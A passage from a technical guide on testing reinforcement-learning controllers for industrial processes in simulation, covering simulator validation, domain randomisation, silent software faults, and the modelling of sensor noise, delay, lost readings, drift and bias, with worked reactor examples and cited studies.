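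For an unstable process, replaying recorded valve positions for hours is too harsh a test, because even an excellent model will diverge from the records. Engineers can instead connect the old controller to the simulator and compare the size and frequency of the temperature swings with those in the records. This test is more lenient, because the controller will correct some of the model's errors. It is best to do both, using short replays to test the model alone and long runs to test the model and controller together.

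Researchers have reduced compounding error but have not removed it. A follow-up study, *Improved Long Short-Term Memory-based Wastewater Treatment Simulators for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues, 2024), fed the model its own predictions during training and scored it on the shape of long predictions. One measure of error over a year, dynamic time warping, improved by up to 98%. This measure compares the shapes of two curves and tolerates shifts in time, so a good score doesn't show that the peaks come at the right moment. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

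If a simulator is accurate for six hours, many six-hour runs from different recorded starting points are better evidence than one month-long run. Engineers should also repeat the validation after training, because a policy will find actions that score well only because the model is wrong, and may find them in conditions that the plant never reached under the old controller.

### Near the limits and behind the valves

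The conditions that matter most are usually the rarest in the data. Of about 6.3 million reactor readings taken over two years, perhaps 300 are above 94 °C, and all of those come from two incidents. A simulator could be badly wrong about both incidents without any visible effect on its average error. Engineers should therefore calculate the error near each limit separately, and count incidents instead of readings when judging how much data they have there.

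Start-ups, shutdowns, past trips and laboratory measurements of the reaction at higher temperatures can provide more data. If there is still no evidence above 94 °C, the simulator can show that a controller keeps the reactor below that temperature, but not how hot the reactor would get if the controller failed to do so.

The simulator also has to reproduce the local control logic between the policy and the valve. This logic includes the PID loops, limits on how far and how fast a valve can move, and protection against *windup*. Windup occurs when a valve is already fully open but the PID's summed term keeps growing, so the valve closes too late afterwards.

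Territo and colleagues found a case in which such details determined the outcome. They simulated a reactor and distillation column with several heat-recovery designs, all under conventional controllers, and increased production by 10%. In the design that recovered the most heat, the cooling valve was at one of its limits for 75% of the run, and the reactor temperature swung between about 83 and 99 °C every 23 minutes. The valve limits and windup protection determined the size of these swings. The other designs settled after the increase.

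The usual stability calculation ignores valve limits. It correctly identified the worst design but was poor at predicting which individual runs would oscillate. Among 2,016 runs, it found 60 of the 82 that oscillated but also raised 173 false alarms. A classifier that used the first 100 minutes after each disturbance found the same number with five false alarms. Although these results come from simulation, they are a good reason to copy the plant's actual PID settings and valve limits into the simulator. Engineers can then replay recorded setpoints and check that the simulated valves move as the real ones did.

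### Varying what the engineers are unsure of

Some constants will remain uncertain after validation, and others change as equipment ages. *Domain randomisation* draws new values for them in each run. *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control* (2025), which deals with a biological process, uses the form

ω⁽ᵏ⁾ = ω₀ + d, with d drawn from a normal distribution,

where ω₀ holds the best estimates of the reaction constants and ω⁽ᵏ⁾ the values for run k. Engineers can vary the constants in training, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of plants, and again in testing. The test range should come from evidence about the plant, such as all the values that fit its records reasonably well. If it is simply the training range, the test shows little more than that training worked.

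Fouling is a good example. Deposits on the reactor's wall add a resistance R to the flow of heat:

1/U = 1/U_clean + R.

With a clean coefficient of 500 watts per square metre per degree and an R of 0.0005, U falls to 400, a loss of 20%. Suppose the clean jacket can remove 125% of the heat that the reaction normally produces. The fouled jacket can then remove only 100%, which leaves no spare cooling to handle a disturbance. A policy that passes every test on a clean reactor may be unable to keep a fouled one below 95 °C.

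The range for U should therefore run from its value just after one cleaning to its value just before the next. Engineers should draw a value once per run, or let U fall slowly during a long run. If they draw a new value at every step, the high and low values average out and the reactor never stays fouled. Pumps that deliver less water, catalysts that lose activity and valves that stick need similar treatment. Some of these problems can occur together. For example, deposits in a cooling circuit can reduce both heat transfer and flow, but independent draws would rarely make both low at once.

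Domain randomisation covers only the errors someone thought to vary. The metabolic-control paper suggests that randomising constants can also compensate for oversimplified assumptions, but this works only if the missing effect resembles a change in one of the constants. The side reaction at 94 °C does not resemble such a change. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that, as far as its researchers know, every proven bound on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomisation assumes at least a finite set of actions. Such bounds would not apply to a controller that can set a valve to any position.

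Evidence from hardware is still modest. *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a policy that was trained on a set of simulated models and controlled a real water tank in a laboratory. On a full-scale heating network in Darmstadt, a calibrated model did not predict the result on the plant. A second simulator with a different structure, such as a learned model alongside a physical one, can reveal some omissions. If a policy passes in one and fails in the other, at least one simulator has an error that affects the test result.

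### Faults in the test software

Even an accurate simulator gives false results if the surrounding software passes on the wrong numbers. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Gou and Lu studied faults between the program that runs the simulation and the one that trains the policy. In four standard simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, they deliberately replaced readings with old ones, set rewards to zero or skipped steps. None of these faults produced an error message.

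A pass mark on the learning curve, which shows how the score improves during training, caught at most one faulty run in ten unless every value was wrong. Most engineers would look at this curve. When the researchers set every reward to zero, the logged score for the pendulum was 0, the best possible, but the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

Most of the other faults did little harm to the policies. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both checks on the curves, 723 produced policies that scored about as well as those from fault-free runs. This is only partly reassuring for a safety test, which uses the log as evidence, because a fault can also corrupt the log. Gou and Lu list a fault in SuperSuit, a library for preparing simulations, that overwrote the last observation of a run with data from the restart. If the simulated reactor ends a run when it reaches 100 °C, the last observation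 records the violation. If the software replaces that observation with the next run's starting temperature of 90 °C, a check that reads the log will miss the violation.

The remedy is a *step ledger*. One program, running next to the simulator, records what the simulator sends and receives at each step. A second does the same next to the policy, and comparing the two records shows where they first differ. The ledger caught every fault in the 585 runs where the researchers tried it, and added about 3% to training time on the pendulum.

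A ledger cannot detect mistakes inside the simulator, because both records will contain the same wrong number. Territo and colleagues check for some of these mistakes automatically. A plant that starts at its normal operating point, without disturbances, must stay there, and a misspelled parameter must stop the program. Without the second check, an engineer who mistyped the name of the fouling parameter could run tests on a clean reactor and believe the tests covered fouling.

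Engineers can test the constraint checks in a similar way, with a scripted run that is certain to violate the constraints. They shut the cooling valve, let the reactor pass 95 °C and then 100 °C, and confirm that the results show both violations with the correct time and size.

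## Adding sensor noise, delay and lost readings

By default, a simulator gives the policy the exact temperature at every step. In a real plant, readings are noisy, arrive late and sometimes go missing. A policy trained on perfect readings may wear out the valve by reacting to noise, or add too much cooling because the thermometer does not yet show the effect of its last adjustment.

### Where the noise belongs

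Noise is added only to the readings that the controller receives, not to the physics or the score. Adding it to the physics would make the simulated reactor behave unlike any real one. If an engineer added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C to the liquid's simulated temperature at every step, each step would start from the temperature left by the previous errors. Without correction, the errors would build up over the 360 steps in an hour to a standard deviation of 0.5 × √360, or 9.5 °C.

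Scoring a controller on noisy readings produces false violations. Suppose the liquid stays at a true 94 °C and the readings have the same 0.5 °C of noise. The 95 °C limit is then two standard deviations away, and if the noise is normally distributed, 2.3% of readings will exceed it. At 8,640 readings a day, that is about 197 false violations, and the highest reading on a typical day would be about 95.9 °C. At a true 96 °C, 2.3% of the readings would fall below the limit and miss a real violation.

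Noise can still cause real violations, and the test should count those. Suppose a simple controller opens the cooling valve by 5 percentage points for each degree the reading rises. Even if the liquid's temperature is steady, the difference between successive readings has a standard deviation of 0.71 °C, so the valve's moves have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. About 40 moves a day would exceed the limit of 10 points per action.

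### Models of noise

*White noise* is a fresh random error at each reading, unrelated to the one before:

reading_k = T_k + σ · w_k,

where T_k is the true temperature, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and w_k is a draw from the standard normal distribution.

Errors on a plant often last longer than one reading, for example when electrical interference comes and goes over a minute or so. A common model of such *correlated noise* carries part of each error over to the next:

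n_k = ρ · n_{k−1} + σ · √(1 − ρ²) · w_k, with ρ = e^(−Δt/τ).

Here Δt is the time between readings, and τ is roughly how long an error persists. With readings every 10 seconds and a τ of 60 seconds, ρ is 0.85. The noise is as large as before, but it is harder to handle because a run of high readings looks like real warming.

Noise can also grow with the signal. *Introduction to the "Industrial Benchmark"* (Hein, Hentschel and colleagues, 2016), an early description of the Siemens test plant, gives the noise in the consumption reading a standard deviation of 1 + 0.02c, where c is the true consumption. The standard deviation is therefore 2 at a consumption of 50 and 7 at 300. Many flow meters behave similarly, so a noise level measured at low load would be too small for a test at full load.

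Rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about q/√12, where q is the size of the rounding step. For steps of 0.5 °C that is 0.14 °C, but the error's pattern can matter more than its size, because the reading stays constant while the liquid warms, then jumps by half a degree in 10 seconds. A controller that uses the rate of change would respond as if the reactor were heating at 3 °C a minute. The simulator should add the noise first and round afterwards, as the instrument does.

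### Delay and lost readings

The usual model of delay is a buffer. With a four-step buffer on the reactor, the policy receives the reading from 40 seconds ago. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues used such buffers for both readings and actions in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020). When they delayed the readings, the reward also came from the old state. That may be acceptable in training, but a constraint check needs the true current state.

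Some instruments delay a change and also spread it over several time steps. Hein and colleagues simulated this in the Industrial Benchmark by averaging the operating costs from five to nine steps earlier, with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. A thermometer inside a protective metal sleeve has a similar lag because the sleeve has to warm up first.

The harm from a lost reading depends on what the control software puts in its place. If the software substitutes zero, the simple controller above treats the reactor as 90 °C too cold and shuts the cooling valve. If the software repeats the last value, the controller can miss a real change in temperature. For example, if the reading freezes at the target of 90 °C while the liquid warms by 1 °C a minute, the controller still receives 90 °C after five minutes, when the liquid has reached 95 °C. Engineers should therefore copy the plant's own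 rule for bad readings into the simulator, including any flag that it sends to the policy.

Noise makes a frozen sensor easier to detect. With white noise of 0.5 °C and readings rounded to 0.1 °C, six identical readings in a row would occur by chance only about once in three months. An alarm triggered by six identical readings would catch a freeze within a minute and rarely go off falsely.

Lost readings also tend to come in groups, for instance when a network switch restarts. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing a particular six in a row would be one in a trillion, so a simulation would practically never include a one-minute outage. A better model has two settings, the chance that an outage begins and its average length.

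### Choosing realistic sizes

A thermometer's data sheet usually gives an accuracy, such as ±1 °C, which covers constant errors as well as noise. The repeatability figure, if there is one, is closer to what a noise model needs. Plant records are better still. Over a steady period, an engineer can subtract each reading from the next, which removes most of the slow movement of the liquid, and calculate

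σ ≈ (standard deviation of the differences) / √2.

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.71 °C, the formula gives a σ of 0.5 °C. It assumes white noise. With the correlated noise described above, it would give 0.2 °C when the true value is 0.5 °C. A second thermometer in the same liquid avoids this problem, because the difference between the two readings contains the noise of both instruments and almost none of the temperature changes.

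Archived data can understate sensor noise because many plant archives store averages, or store a new value only after a large enough change. It is safer to record the raw signal for a few days at the point where the policy will read it. The same recording shows how often readings go missing and for how long.

Engineers can measure delay by comparing when the instrument took a reading with when the controller received it. But if they fitted the simulator to logged readings, the model may already include some of that delay, and delaying the simulated readings by the full amount would count that part twice.

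Testing with noise, delay and lost readings at their measured levels shows whether the controller copes with ordinary readings, and testing at two and four times those levels shows how much margin it has. Varying the three one at a time at first helps make the cause of a failure clear.

### How much noise and delay hurt trained controllers

The 2020 suite from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues was an early attempt to standardise such tests. It added adjustable faults to simulated robots, with three preset levels:

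| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Delay of readings and of actions, in steps | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Probability that a sensor sticks or drops out | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Length of each sensor fault, in steps | 1 | 5 | 10 |

These levels suited simulated robots and should not be copied to a plant. If every healthy reading had a 10% chance of starting a ten-step freeze, the sensor would be stuck about half the time.

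At the easy level, the algorithms came close to their best scores with one difficulty at a time. When the researchers combined these difficulties with others, such as changes to the robot's body, one algorithm's score on a walking task fell from 983 to 514 at the easy level and 75 at the medium level. The algorithm had trained under the same difficulties but had no special means of handling them.

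Those results are six years old, and other test suites have followed, including RRLS for continuous control and Robust-Gymnasium for a wider range of robot tasks. The latest is a library presented in *RobustRLlib*, in which Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 algorithms designed for robustness, using 273 settings of noise, delay and other changes. These algorithms did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict which disturbances it handled well. An engineer therefore cannot assume that an algorithm described as robust to sensor noise will tolerate the noise on a particular plant.

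Noise and delay can also make each other worse. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) reports that, for a simulated running robot, 20% noise cut the score by 40% and a longer delay cut it by about half, but the two together cut it by 84%.

A more encouraging result comes from flow control. In *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, Kong and Fresca (2026) simulated a cylinder in a stream, which sheds vortices from alternate sides. Their controller rotates the cylinder to reduce a combination of drag and sideways force, but its only input is the sideways force. They added noise to that input and calculated the score from the true forces. They ran each noise level from the same eight starting states and paired each controlled run with an uncontrolled run from the same state.

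| Noise as a share of the signal's natural scale | Reduction compared with no control |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.83 ± 0.14% |
| 12% | 3.83 ± 0.18% |
| 29% | 3.76 ± 0.19% |
| 59% | 3.63 ± 0.19% |

The largest noise reduced the benefit by only about 5%. But the controller was a fixed formula derived from a learned model, much simpler than a neural network. It uses the reading only to work out the timing of the vortices, and the size of its rotation has a fixed cap, so a bad reading can mistime an action but cannot make it large. Kong and Fresca also used only one random noise sequence for each start and noise level, so the variation between sequences is unknown. The score is an average over the run, so a brief excursion past a limit would barely change it.

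The same study reports a much worse result on a chaotic equation that researchers use as a test problem. When the noise in its readings was about as large as the signal, a neural policy with a learned correction scored 136 on the control objective, where lower is better, compared with 65 without the noise.

### Filtering, training with noise, and memory

The simplest remedy is to average recent readings. Averaging n readings with white noise divides the noise by √n, but the average describes the reactor as it was (n − 1)/2 readings ago. For the reactor, with 0.5 °C of noise and a temperature rising by 1 °C a minute:

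| Readings averaged | Remaining noise | Delay | Error caused by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 °C | 0 seconds | 0 °C |
| 4 | 0.25 °C | 15 seconds | 0.25 °C |
| 9 | 0.17 °C | 40 seconds | 0.67 °C |
| 25 | 0.10 °C | 120 seconds | 2.0 °C |

With 25 readings, the average is still 93 °C when the liquid reaches its 95 °C limit. Averaging four readings would be better here. Correlated noise makes long averages even less useful. With a τ of 60 seconds, averaging 25 readings leaves 0.30 °C of noise instead of 0.10 °C, with the same delay.

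An *observer* is a filter that uses a model of the process to avoid most of the delay. It predicts the next value from its last estimate and the latest action, and then corrects the prediction slightly towards the reading. Kong and Fresca gave the reading a weight of one tenth:

estimate = 0.9 × prediction + 0.1 × reading.

On eight new test cases, adding the observer reduced the controller's cost under noise from 135 to 75 without retraining. A policy trained directly on the noisy problem reached 72, but training it took almost ten million simulated steps.

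The same formula would cut the reactor's noise to about 0.11 °C. The remaining lag depends on the model, because the estimate's error settles at nine times the model's error per step. There is no lag if the model correctly predicts the rise of 1 °C a minute, but the estimate trails the liquid's temperature by 1.5 °C if the model predicts no rise. The researchers also had the advantage of fitting the study's observer to noise-free data, which no plant can provide.

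Engineers can instead add noise during training, so that the policy learns not to overreact. This has a drawback when the policy receives only the latest reading, because one reading is not enough to distinguish noise from real warming. Suppose the true temperature in training varies around 90 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the same as the noise. The best estimate from a reading of 92 °C is then 91 °C, so the policy learns to respond about half as strongly. That is sensible in normal operation but dangerous when the cooling has failed and the reading is 96 °C. Training therefore needs to include large rises in the true temperature as well as noise, so that the policy also learns to respond strongly to very high readings.

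Memory lets the policy use more than the latest reading. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe two common forms, which are adding recent readings to the policy's input and using a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Past actions also help, especially when there is a delay. With a 40-second delay, the reading does not yet show the effect of the last four valve settings. A policy without memory may hold the valve wide open until the reading falls, even though the cooling already under way is enough. If its input includes those four settings, it can learn to start closing the valve earlier. But a policy with memory takes more training and can come to rely on a delay of exactly four steps, so the delay should vary in training.

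For a slow process like the reactor, a short filter combined with a few past actions is a reasonable first choice. Operators can inspect a filter and adjust it separately, which they cannot do with a recurrent network. Any change to the filter also changes the delay, so engineers should repeat the tests afterwards.

### From noisy simulation to hardware

EXL-50U, a fusion experiment in China that uses magnetic coils to hold a ring of hot plasma in place, shows how a noise test can compare with results on the machine. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, trained a policy to set the coil voltages every millisecond from the errors in the plasma's current, radial position and vertical position.

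In simulation without noise, the policy kept the current within 2 kA of its 495 kA target and the radial position within 5 mm. The researchers then added noise with a standard deviation of 6 kA to the current and 2 cm to both positions, and delayed the feedback by 2 ms, or two control steps. The plasma oscillated moderately in the vertical direction but stayed within safe limits.

On the machine, the policy controlled the current and radial position for 650 ms. The average radial error was 5 mm, compared with 16 mm in a similar discharge under PID control. The average current error was almost the same, but the current varied more under the policy, with a standard deviation of 7.4 kA versus 4.5 kA and a largest error of 32 kA versus 19 kA. Some of the difference may be chance, because only two discharges were compared.

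In simulation, noise visibly affected only the result for vertical position, and the hardware trial could not check that result. The policy was too slow for the fastest part of the task, so a conventional PID loop controlled vertical position in every experiment. Computing time is part of the delay, and a test should use the policy's longest computing time, which was 0.413 ms here, rather than its average of 0.056 ms.

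The policy also failed to keep the plasma fully stable in a different magnetic arrangement, the divertor configuration. Guo and colleagues attribute this to their simulator, which treats the plasma as a rigid body and so leaves out changes in its shape. More sensor noise would not have revealed the problem, because noise changes the policy's inputs, not the simulated physics.

Other machines have failed for similar reasons. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy that succeeded in simulation but was brittle in the laboratory, largely because the model omitted a damping term. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), Lorentz, Egli and colleagues trained policies in simulation to swing a five-tonne loader onto two wheels with its arm between 29° and 31°. On the real machine, all 12 attempts at 31° succeeded, but at 34° the loader tipped onto its bucket in 3 of 14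 attempts.

A noise test also says little about bias, which no amount of averaging removes.

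## Testing for sensor drift and bias

White noise of 0.5 °C makes the reactor's temperature reading fluctuate, but it averages out to roughly 0.005 °C over a day's 8,640 readings. Drift accumulates instead. A thermometer that reads 0.5 °C lower each month changes by less than 0.02 °C in a day, too little to affect a one-day test, but it reads 5 °C low after ten months.

Sensor drift and bias are common faults. In building ventilation, they account for more than a quarter of the faults in the units that control airflow to each zone, according to *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021).

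### How a controller passes bias on to the plant

A reading is the true value plus bias plus noise. A controller with integral action, such as a PID loop, keeps adjusting the valve until the average reading equals its target r. The noise averages to zero, so the plant settles where

true value = r − bias.

Without a controller, a drifting thermometer would not change the liquid's temperature. Lund University's lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) list feeding measurement errors into the system as one of the bad properties of feedback.

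Many learned policies have no integral action and simply turn the latest readings into a valve position. Suppose that, near the target, a policy opens the cooling valve by K percentage points for each degree the reading rises, and each point eventually lowers the temperature by G degrees. The strength of the feedback loop is k = G · K. If b is the bias and x is the distance of the true temperature from the target, the policy responds to x + b, and the reactor settles where

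x = −k · (x + b)

x · (1 + k) = −k · b

x = −k/(1 + k) · b.

If the controller changes its output by 10 points per degree and each point changes the temperature by 0.4 °C, k is 4, and each degree of sensor bias shifts the true temperature by −0.8 °C. As k grows, the shift approaches the −1 °C per degree of bias that integral action produces.

Schuster (2020) gives the general form of this result in *System Identification and Robust Control*. In the same loop, a fraction 1/(1 + k) of any lasting disturbance remains, and the policy follows a fraction k/(1 + k) of any sensor bias, so the two fractions add up to 1. A policy with a k of 4 therefore removes 80% of a disturbance but also follows 80% of a bias. Weakening the policy's response makes it less sensitive to bias, but it then handles real disturbances less well.

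A neural network has no fixed K, but engineers can measure the effect of a bias by adding 1 °C to the simulated reading and waiting for the true temperature to settle. The result holds only for small biases. A larger bias may push the policy into conditions that were absent from its training, where it can fail completely. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) reports that a constant bias in one gyroscope stopped a four-legged robot from walking in all 16 simulated runs. Most plants tolerate errors better than a walking robot does, but engineers should still test the largest bias they expect instead of extrapolating from a small one.

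### Ten months on the invented reactor

Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads 0.5 °C lower each month and nobody recalibrates it.

| Month | Bias | Reading, with integral action | True temperature, with integral action | Reading, k = 4 | True temperature, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 °C | 90 °C | 90 °C | 90 °C | 90 °C |
| 4 | −2 °C | 90 °C | 92 °C | 89.6 °C | 91.6 °C |
| 8 | −4 °C | 90 °C | 94 °C | 89.2 °C | 93.2 °C |
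| 10 | −5 °C | 90 °C | 95 °C | 89.0 °C | 94.0 °C |
| 20 | −10 °C | 90 °C | 100 °C | 88.0 °C | 98.0 °C |

With integral action, the liquid reaches its 95 °C limit after ten months. If ordinary disturbances move its temperature by up to 1 °C, the first violations come after eight months. Checking the thermometer's readings would reveal no violation even in month 20, when the liquid reaches the trip point, so the test has to check the true temperature. The drift would also cause errors in a safety filter that uses this thermometer.

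The policy without integral action takes 12.5 months to reach the limit. By then its temperature reading has fallen 1.25 °C below the target, which an attentive operator might notice. Integral action removes this gap, so the only remaining sign of drift is that the valve gradually closes, which keeps the liquid hotter.

### Injecting drift into the simulator

Engineers add the bias to the true value before the noise and the rounding. The bias can take several forms:

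| Form | Bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | a · t | an ageing thermometer |
| Step | b₀ from a chosen moment on | calibration against a faulty reference |
| Fouling curve | B · (1 − e^(−t/τ)) | deposits that build up and level off |
| Wrong gain | (g − 1) · (true value − c) | a calibration that is correct only at the value c |

A wrong gain is easy to overlook. If the thermometer has a gain of 0.8 but is correct at the target of 90 °C, the reactor runs normally at that temperature. But the thermometer reads 94 °C when the liquid reaches 95 °C, and 98 °C when it reaches 100 °C, so the controller underestimates how far the liquid has overheated.

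The realistic size of sensor drift depends heavily on the instrument. *Aging of nuclear plant resistance temperature detectors* describes ageing tests in which the 19 thermometers that did not fail stayed within ±0.2 °C. *Degradation of nuclear plant temperature sensors* reports short-term drifts of up to 1 °C. The invented reactor's drift of 0.5 °C a month would therefore be severe for a good thermometer.

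Sensors in dirty liquids can be much worse. Ohmura, Thürlimann and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Long-term Wear and Tear of Ion-Selective pH Sensors*, tested 12 pH sensors in treated urine over two years. After one year without calibration, two of the commercial types could read as high as 8.3 at a true pH of 7. The drift began as soon as the sensors entered the liquid, whereas the standard wastewater benchmark simulates a period of perfect operation first. Nor was it a straight line. Two sensors of one type even reversed direction, one after about 480 days and the other after about 630. A better description let the rate of drift wander:

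rate_{k+1} = rate_k + s · w_k

bias_{k+1} = bias_k + rate_k · Δt,

where w_k is a random draw and s sets how quickly the rate changes.

Some errors come and go instead, for example with room temperature. In Control's *Simulating drift, stiction and lost motion* (2024), control engineer Russell Rhinehart suggests modeling these like correlated noise, but with a much longer memory. As a rule of thumb, he sets the time constant to a third of a typical episode's length and the standard deviation to a fifth of the range.

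The simulation should also include recalibration, because correcting a sensor can itself disrupt control. If a technician corrects the reactor's thermometer after ten months, the reading jumps from 90 °C to 95 °C. A controller that adds 5 points of valve opening per degree then outputs an increase of 25 points at once, which exceeds the limit of 10. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such a jump at a real cooling plant with a learned controller, after technicians calibrated the temperature sensors on its chillers.

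Calibration can also introduce errors. In *Adding realism to simulated sensors and actuators*, Rosen, Rieger and colleagues studied 286 days of data from an ammonium sensor at a small Swedish treatment plant. They counted 102 calibrations or cleanings, and a faulty calibration left the sensor with the wrong gain 4% of the time. Their simulated sensor switches at random between normal operation and six other states, including drift, a constant offset and calibration. The chance of leaving a state at each step is one divided by the state's average length in steps, so engineers can set this chance from maintenance records. But the model allows only one fault per sensor at a time, so it can't simulate a drifting sensor that also freezes.

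When a plant has several sensors of one type, a simple model splits each bias into two parts:

bias of sensor i = shared drift + own drift of sensor i.

Engineers can then test one sensor drifting alone, all of them drifting together, and mixtures of the two.

A run should cover at least one full calibration interval and the reset at its end. For safety-related sensors in nuclear plants, the interval is about 18 to 24 months, according to *Online Sensor Calibration Assessment in Nuclear Power Systems*. Staff at wastewater plants may service their sensors every week or two. Rosén, Jeppsson and Vanrolleghem proposed a longer version of the wastewater benchmark because its one-week evaluation was too short to assess such slow effects realistically.

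Simulating ten months of reactor operation would take about 2.6 million steps. Since the reactor settles far faster than the thermometer drifts, engineers can instead hold the bias at 0, −1, −2 °C and so on, and simulate one day at each level. They still need some full-length runs to test resets, slow processes such as fouling, and any policy that keeps learning after installation.

### Biased sensors in wastewater aeration

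In *Sensor bias impact on efficient aeration control during diurnal load variations* (2021), Samuelsson, Olsson and colleagues simulated part of the Henriksdal wastewater plant in Stockholm, where bacteria use oxygen to convert ammonium. An outer controller adjusts the oxygen setpoint between 1 and 3.8 mg/L to keep the ammonium in the treated water at 1 mg/L. Inner controllers maintain that setpoint in three aerated zones. All the controllers are conventional, so the study shows how bias affects the process and the control structure, but not how a learned policy would react.

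The researchers gave the ammonium and oxygen sensors biases of 1 mg/L in either direction. Fouling can cause errors of this size in oxygen sensors. In earlier tests, one type read about 1 mg/L low after a month of bacterial growth, and another read about 1 mg/L high after 14 days.

An ammonium sensor that read 1 mg/L high reduced the energy efficiency of aeration by about 25%. That is more than this control method was expected to save in the first place. The derivation above explains the loss. With a target of 1 and a bias of 1, the controller is really aiming for an ammonium level of zero, and at peak load it pushes the oxygen to or near its upper limit in the attempt. (The paper's abstract blames a negative bias, but its explanation and conclusions identify a positive one.)

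With the opposite bias, energy efficiency improved because the controller left more ammonium in the water. In a test that measured only energy use, this fault would look like an improvement. Checking the true ammonium level against its limit would reveal the fault, but engineers need to test bias in both directions to find it.

Samuelsson and colleagues had expected the outer controller to compensate for a biased oxygen sensor in an inner loop by changing the setpoint, but the limits on the setpoint prevented this. When a sensor read 1 mg/L low, the minimum setpoint of 1 mg/L meant a true minimum of 2 mg/L, so the sensor's zone received too much air when loads were low at night. A learned policy that chooses setpoints could have the same problem, even if the sensor measuring the final result is accurate.

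The study is also a useful example of how to limit the number of runs. Five sensor biases and two kinds of load variation, at three levels each, give 2,187 combinations. The researchers chose 57 of them using a standard method, the Box–Behnken design, and fitted a regression to the results. In each run, they simulated 180 days and evaluated the last seven, because the sludge takes months to reach a steady state. The effects of the biases mostly added up, with one notable interaction between the biases of the ammonium sensor and the last oxygen sensor.

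The Box–Behnken design leaves out runs in which every factor is at an extreme. Samuelsson and colleagues considered such combinations uncommon, but the pH sensors in Ohmura and colleagues' study drifted together. Engineers using this design should therefore add runs in which all sensors of one type have the same large bias. Regression also smooths over abrupt failures, which are more likely with a neural network than with PI controllers. Regression is a reasonable way to find the most important sensors, but engineers should then simulate the worst combinations directly.

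### A "self-correcting" agent and its digital twin

Some researchers give the policy a second source of information. In *Achieving Long-Term Autonomy*, Monroy, Paco and colleagues (2025) simulated nine years of automatic watering with hourly weather data from Arequipa, Peru. Every hour, a policy chose no water, a small amount or a large amount to keep the soil moisture at 0.6. One policy received only the reading from a drifting sensor. The other, called self-correcting, also received the moisture value from a *digital twin*, a model that runs alongside the system being controlled.

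| | Sensor only | Sensor and twin |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 57,556 | 415,662 |
| Typical moisture error | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Water used, in units | 156 | 716 |

The sensor's reading drifted upward by 0.001 a day. After 600 days the drift equalled the target of 0.6, so the sensor would have read 0.6 in completely dry soil. After nine years the drift had reached about 3.3. The sensor-only policy almost stopped watering, as the derivation predicts for a sensor that reads too high. Few operators would leave such a sensor uncalibrated for nine years.

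The comparison provides little evidence about self-correction, because the twin was the simulation itself and its output was the true soil moisture. Monroy and colleagues acknowledge this and leave imperfect twins to later work. They also report that the policy learned to ignore the sensor. It therefore relied on the twin's perfect readings instead of learning to calibrate the sensor.

This improvement therefore depends on the twin being accurate. If a policy with integral action follows only the twin, the twin's error replaces the sensor's bias. A twin that reads 0.1 too high would leave the soil at 0.5, and a twin that drifted as fast as the sensor would eventually cause the same failure.

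On a real plant, a twin that runs on its equations alone can accumulate errors, and it will miss problems the equations leave out, such as a burst pipe or a fouled jacket. If engineers keep correcting it with the drifting sensor, it takes on the drift. For example, if the sensor reads 2 °C low, engineers use the observer from the noise tests, which gives each new reading a weight of one tenth, and errors in the model persist from step to step, the estimate will be 1.9 °C low after five minutes. A twin can correct drift only with information from another source, such as laboratory samples or other instruments.

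A fairer test would repeat the nine years with twins that are wrong by 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and with one that drifts. It would also include a policy that receives only the twin's output. If that policy, given the perfect twin, did as well as the one that also receives the sensor reading, the sensor would have contributed nothing.

### Telling drift from a real change

A thermometer's reading is the sum of the true temperature and the sensor's bias, so one thermometer alone can't separate them. If the reading rises by 1 °C, either the liquid is warmer or the bias has increased. A good controller removes even this sign of a change by keeping the reading at its target. On the reactor, the cooling valve slowly closes as the thermometer drifts low, but it would also close if the cooling water became colder or the feed less reactive.

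Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2022) found in *Data-Driven Drift Detection in Real Process Tanks* that sensor drift is difficult to detect in practice. They searched data from five tanks at three wastewater plants for days that differed from the previous 99. Most of the days they found had unusually high flow or concentrations, which were real changes rather than sensor drift. They classified six detections as drift in a tank that switched its aeration on and off, but only one in total across the other four tanks, whose controllers adjusted the air continuously. The method generally missed sensors that drifted low, because a low reading also looks like good treatment.

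The operators had sometimes changed a setpoint instead of calibrating the sensor, and had not logged the change. This solved the immediate problem but made faulty data look normal. A simulator fitted to such records would model the sensor's bias as part of the process.

Detecting drift therefore requires a second source of information. Engineers can compare the options on the simulated reactor, here with three thermometers and a true drift of −4 °C:

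| Method | One thermometer drifts | All three drift together | The jacket fouls, with no drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two thermometers | alarm, if one of the two has drifted | no alarm | no alarm |
| Voting among three | identifies the faulty one | no alarm | no alarm |
| Energy balance | alarm | alarm | false alarm |
| Comparison with a model | alarm | alarm | false alarm, unless the model includes fouling |

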